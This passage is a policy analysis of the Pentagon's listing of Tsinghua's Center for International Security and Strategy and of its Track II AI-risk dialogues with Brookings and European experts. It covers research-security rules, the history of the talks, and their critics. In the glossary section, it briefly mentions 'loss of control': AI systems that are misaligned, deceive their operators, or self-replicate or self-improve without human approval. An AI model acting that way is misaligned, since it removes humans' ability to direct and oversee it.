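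Restrictions also harm scientists already in the United States. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 US-based researchers of Chinese descent for a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Most responded during the final months of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics, so the survey does not measure the effect of the newer funding rules. The results suggest that enforcement can drive away researchers the government did not mean to target.

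Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, told Hollingsworth that the Pentagon's review implied wrongdoing without evidence, and she worried that universities would be held liable for partnerships that predated the list. The five-year check on co-authors gives her some reason to worry, although it leads to mitigation rather than automatic refusal. In *Request from Stanford faculty to strike SAFE Research ACT from NDAA* (2025), Stanford academics had objected to an even broader measure, arguing that trust in the American system helps attract talent. Congress left that measure out of the final defence act and passed the narrower Section 215.

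China rejects the US approach. Its Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of "generalizing the concept of national security" and of turning scientific cooperation into a weapon, Kharon reports. The first charge has some merit when a ban covers every employee of a large civilian university and the government does not publish its evidence. It is a weaker defence of Tsinghua in particular, because the university's own leaders have advertised its military research.

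US lists are getting longer. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that the government tends to use a new power first on targets that are easy to justify and then to widen it. The Section 1286 list began with military academies and defence universities and later added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Tsinghua is an obvious candidate for the next update because it has more documented defence work than many civilian universities. It also has unusually strong American connections. The chief executives of Nvidia, Apple and AMD sit on its business school's advisory board, according to AsiaOne.

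## The Pentagon's listing of Tsinghua's security centre and its AI dialogues

CISS is the only part of Tsinghua on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list. It is a policy institute with no laboratory. Its researchers write about foreign affairs, receive visiting diplomats and scholars, and hold unofficial talks with American and European experts on the dangers of AI in war.

### CISS and its ties to the Chinese state

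Tsinghua set up CISS in November 2018. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, led it in its early years. Its current director, Da Wei, specialises in American foreign policy. According to his official CISS biography, *DA Wei*, he spent more than two decades at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank that foreign analysts have long linked to the Ministry of State Security. He then became assistant president of the University of International Relations, which is also on the Section 1286 list, and moved to Tsinghua in January 2021. Tsinghua credits him with "hundreds of policy papers" for the Chinese government.

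CISS says that a deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee heads the centre's management committee. Its listed senior scholars include Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general. CISS also does commissioned research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, according to its *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), a report on its European talks. Party oversight and government commissions are normal for a policy institute at a Chinese public university, but they mean that CISS lacks the independence from government that an American think tank can claim.

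### What the listing forbids

The Pentagon added CISS to the 1286 list on 24 June 2025. It was one of 18 Chinese additions in UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list*, most of them science and engineering universities or institutes. CISS was still on the list in the July 2026 update.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a specific reason for listing CISS. The Department of War list gives only names and aliases, and the accompanying press release gives a single justification for all 130 institutions. Since the law allows listing on several grounds, the listing doesn't show which one officials applied, or that CISS ever passed on any technology.

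The listing does not prohibit a privately funded dialogue, because the funding ban covers only university research that the Pentagon pays for. CISS's American partner in the AI talks is the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the talks' known funders are private foundations. Even if an official counted the talks as research, there would be no Pentagon money to withhold. The list is also not a sanctions list, so it does not freeze funds or make it an offence to meet anyone.

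Individual Americans have more to consider. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence who leads the American team, is also a professor at Stanford. A university scientist with a Pentagon grant could attend the talks but could not bring a CISS fellow into the work funded by the grant. The ban also reaches unlisted parts of Tsinghua through people who hold two posts. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, is also vice dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance, and the Pentagon could not fund a project with that institute if she took part.

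Official advice covers more than the law restricts. The Department of War recommended "strict caution" over any collaboration, funding or data-sharing with a listed institution, and the University of Illinois extended its own warning to informal collaborations. A cautious university could therefore discourage a trip that the law allows.

### Seven years of talks with Brookings

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a security conference at Tsinghua, in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying about bilateral talks, and the teams first met that October. Participants described this history in a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, worried about an arms race in which each country built up its military AI because it misread the other's plans. He hoped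 to follow the example of nuclear non-proliferation, in which norms began between two superpowers and later spread.

Money for the talks came from the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thought this privacy and the dinners around the meetings did much to build trust.

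He also valued the memos that each side wrote early on about the "failure modes" of AI, the ways a system can go wrong. A government that believes its rival is ignorant of these dangers may expect the rival to deploy unsafe weapons quickly, and may cut its own testing to keep up. A memo showing that the rival's experts understand the dangers gives it less excuse to do so, but only if the rival's government listens to those experts.

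Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the talks in which players could not tell whether China or the United States had caused an accident, which let them discuss it without defending their own country. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and worked out how an AI error in a conventional war might lead to escalation that neither government wanted. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each side feared most.

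The most visible product is a pair of glossaries, which the teams wrote separately without trying to agree on joint definitions. American experts wrote Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), drawing heavily on Pentagon documents, and Chinese experts published their own companion volumes, so readers can see where the meanings diverge. The American version came out in August 2024, with nine terms added in March 2025 and one in January 2026.

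One entry is "loss of control", which the American experts define as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. They include cases where the system is misaligned (it pursues goals its designers did not intend) or is capable of deception, self-improvement or self-replication. The definition matters in a negotiation because two governments could agree to the same text but commit to different things if one used the phrase for a drone that had lost its radio link and the other used it for a system that deceived its operators.

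The first round after the listing took place in Dubai in November 2025. Kahl and Da attended, according to CISS (2025). The experts discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and worked through scenarios about non-state actors and about AI systems that behave inconsistently.

The fourteenth round took place in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026. CISS (2026) reports that more than 40 people took part. They returned to what "loss of control" means and how to prevent it, and discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists or other non-state actors and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security. The agenda had moved some way from the battlefield questions of the early rounds towards dangers that neither government would create on purpose.

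CISS has not announced a fifteenth round since then, but the teams held an interim meeting in Geneva on 17 June. CISS's *Events* also lists unnumbered Tsinghua–Brookings Track II talks in New York in late September.

Participants on both sides say that the main obstacle is political. Xiao said in the webinar that talks became harder as sanctions increased. In her September 2026 article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao wrote that researchers needed to be able to take part without worrying about future travel, academic exchanges or their reputations. She recommended meeting virtually or in third countries. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, describes the dialogue's progress as "jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing.

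### Talks with Europeans and among scientists

CISS runs a similar series with European experts, in partnership with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts. In four rounds in 2024 and 2025, the experts studied cases such as a military AI system mistaking a civilian ship for a hostile one, perhaps because its training data contained too few ships of that type. The countries involved might then have no agreed way to contact each other. The experts proposed starting with modest steps, such as sharing information about technical faults, and suggested inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers, which would bring the talks closer to government. CISS (2026) reports that a fifth round, on the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors, took place in Munich on 10 February 2026, the day before the American round began.

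The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series that CISS does not host, began in England in October 2023. They bring together leading computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The talks deal more with the design and testing of advanced AI than with military doctrine. The listing of CISS does not cover Yao's or Zhang's institutes.

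### Mutual interest and its critics

R. David Edelman, a member of the American team and a former White House official, argues for the dialogue in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with Hass. He says that the two governments do not trust each other but share an interest in avoiding an accidental war and in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. He argues that officials have little time to study such problems at length, but outsiders can try out ideas, and a government can then adopt the useful ones and disown the rest.

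Other supporters stress what Washington can learn. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials expect official safety talks to give insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Track II talks can provide some of the same insight. The American team noticed, for example, that its Chinese counterparts were more doubtful about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human abilities across most tasks. Dong Ting of CISS explained that many Chinese developers concentrated on practical applications. Americans could read such views in print, but they need a meeting to ask their counterparts what would change their minds. The views also become outdated quickly. By September 2026, Xiao was citing the heads of Chinese AI companies who now spoke publicly about AGI.

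One objection is that the Chinese participants are not independent. Joske, who led the work on ASPI's tracker, argued in his 2022 book *Spies and Lies* that the Ministry of State Security had used think tanks and scholars to persuade Western elites that China's rise would be peaceful. His examples come mostly from before CISS existed, but Da's career at CICIR and CISS's conduct abroad make it fair to question the participants' independence. During the June visit to Geneva, according to CISS (2026), Xiao explained military AI terms to a UN meeting using official Chinese positions, and China's disarmament ambassador briefed the delegation.

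CISS's writing also tends to favour Beijing. Xiao wants Washington to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before official talks, which would suit China whether or not it made AI safer. But in the same article she criticises Beijing for failing to set out a clear public agenda for those talks.

CISS is also useful partly because it is close to the state. A Chinese academic with no official contacts might speak more freely, but could tell Washington less about how officials think and would have more trouble getting a message to them. The American team includes former officials for the same reason. It makes sense to treat what CISS says as informed by the government rather than as neutral opinion.

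Another worry is that the dialogues could leak sensitive research. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has defended the Section 1286 list as a way to protect taxpayer-funded research, though he was not talking about policy dialogues. Much of the Brookings material carries little risk because the glossary uses public documents and the scenarios are invented. Discussions of AI alignment or biological threats could be more sensitive if an expert described unpublished methods. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to detect in a closed meeting.

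It is also doubtful whether any of this affects the PLA. No public evidence shows that the PLA has changed a system or a rule because of the talks. CISS can reach military academics, but they do not command forces or buy weapons. In May 2026 CISS discussed AI risks and the Track II talks with experts from the PLA's National Defense University, according to its *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026), and a former academic from that university joined the Geneva delegation.

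The Chinese participants give the sceptics some support. In the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of CISS advises both countries to deepen the principles they already share and not to rush into substantive military talks. He also notes that verification is difficult. A country can promise human control over a weapon, but a rival cannot easily inspect the software to see whether a person makes the decision.

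Some critics object to the whole approach, so moving the AI talks to another Chinese university would not satisfy them. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House China committee before Moolenaar, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the United States should try to win its competition with China, not just manage it. They thought the Biden administration had put a short-term thaw ahead of that goal.

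Replacing CISS as host might address concerns about Tsinghua's military AI laboratory or CISS's own staff, but a replacement would be hard to find. Fudan is also on the Section 1286 list, and other Chinese hosts also bring people with official ties. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs led a delegation to Track II talks in New York in February 2026 that included Da and a former deputy head of the Central Military Commission's office for international cooperation, according to Tsinghua University.

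### Unofficial talks and official results

The Brookings dialogue's best claim to influence concerns nuclear weapons. By spring 2024 its participants had agreed that humans, not AI, must make the final decision to use them. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over that decision in Lima in November 2024. Kahl mentioned this with pride, but the timing doesn't prove that the talks caused the agreement. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022, so neither government needed the dialogue to suggest the idea. The dialogue may still have helped by showing American officials that Chinese experts could accept it.

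Despite good relations between its experts, the Track II dialogue did not prepare officials for the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings had hoped that official and unofficial talks would inform each other, and the Track II teams had been meeting for more than four years. Yet Hass calls the official meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

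Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. Later that month the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled a further exchange for November, according to statements from both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

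The channel resembles Xiao's proposal, in her article of 3 September, that agencies in both countries name emergency contacts for AI accidents so that neither country would mistake a malfunction for an attack. The announcement came about three weeks later, which is very little time for an article to shape an agreement between governments, and officials could easily have copied the idea from existing nuclear hotlines. Her earlier private discussions might have mattered more, but there is no public record that they did. The announcement did not establish how the channel would work or whether the PLA would use it in a crisis.

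### Participation since the listing

There is no public evidence that the listing made anyone leave the Brookings dialogue. CISS reported more than 30 participants at the June and October 2024 rounds, before the listing. After it, CISS again reported more than 30 in Dubai, then more than 40 in Munich. These totals don't show whether the same people attended each time, and they exclude anyone who declined an invitation.

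The timing weakly suggests that the listing disrupted the dialogues. The teams met about every four months between February 2024 and February 2025, but did not meet again until the Dubai round nine months later. The listing fell within that gap, but so did the first months of Trump's second term and a trade war, either of which could explain the delay.

Foreign organisations have continued to work with CISS. Three months after the listing, Minderoo invited its researchers to a New York roundtable on military AI, which US government representatives also attended, according to CISS (2025). In 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, signed a partnership agreement with Tsinghua to formalise its work with the centre. A delegation from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, visited in November to discuss AI and biotechnology. None of these organisations depends on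 Pentagon research grants the way many university scientists do, so their work with CISS does little to show whether such scientists now stay away. Xiao's September article describes researchers' fears about taking part, but it does not name anyone who withdrew or mention the Pentagon's list.
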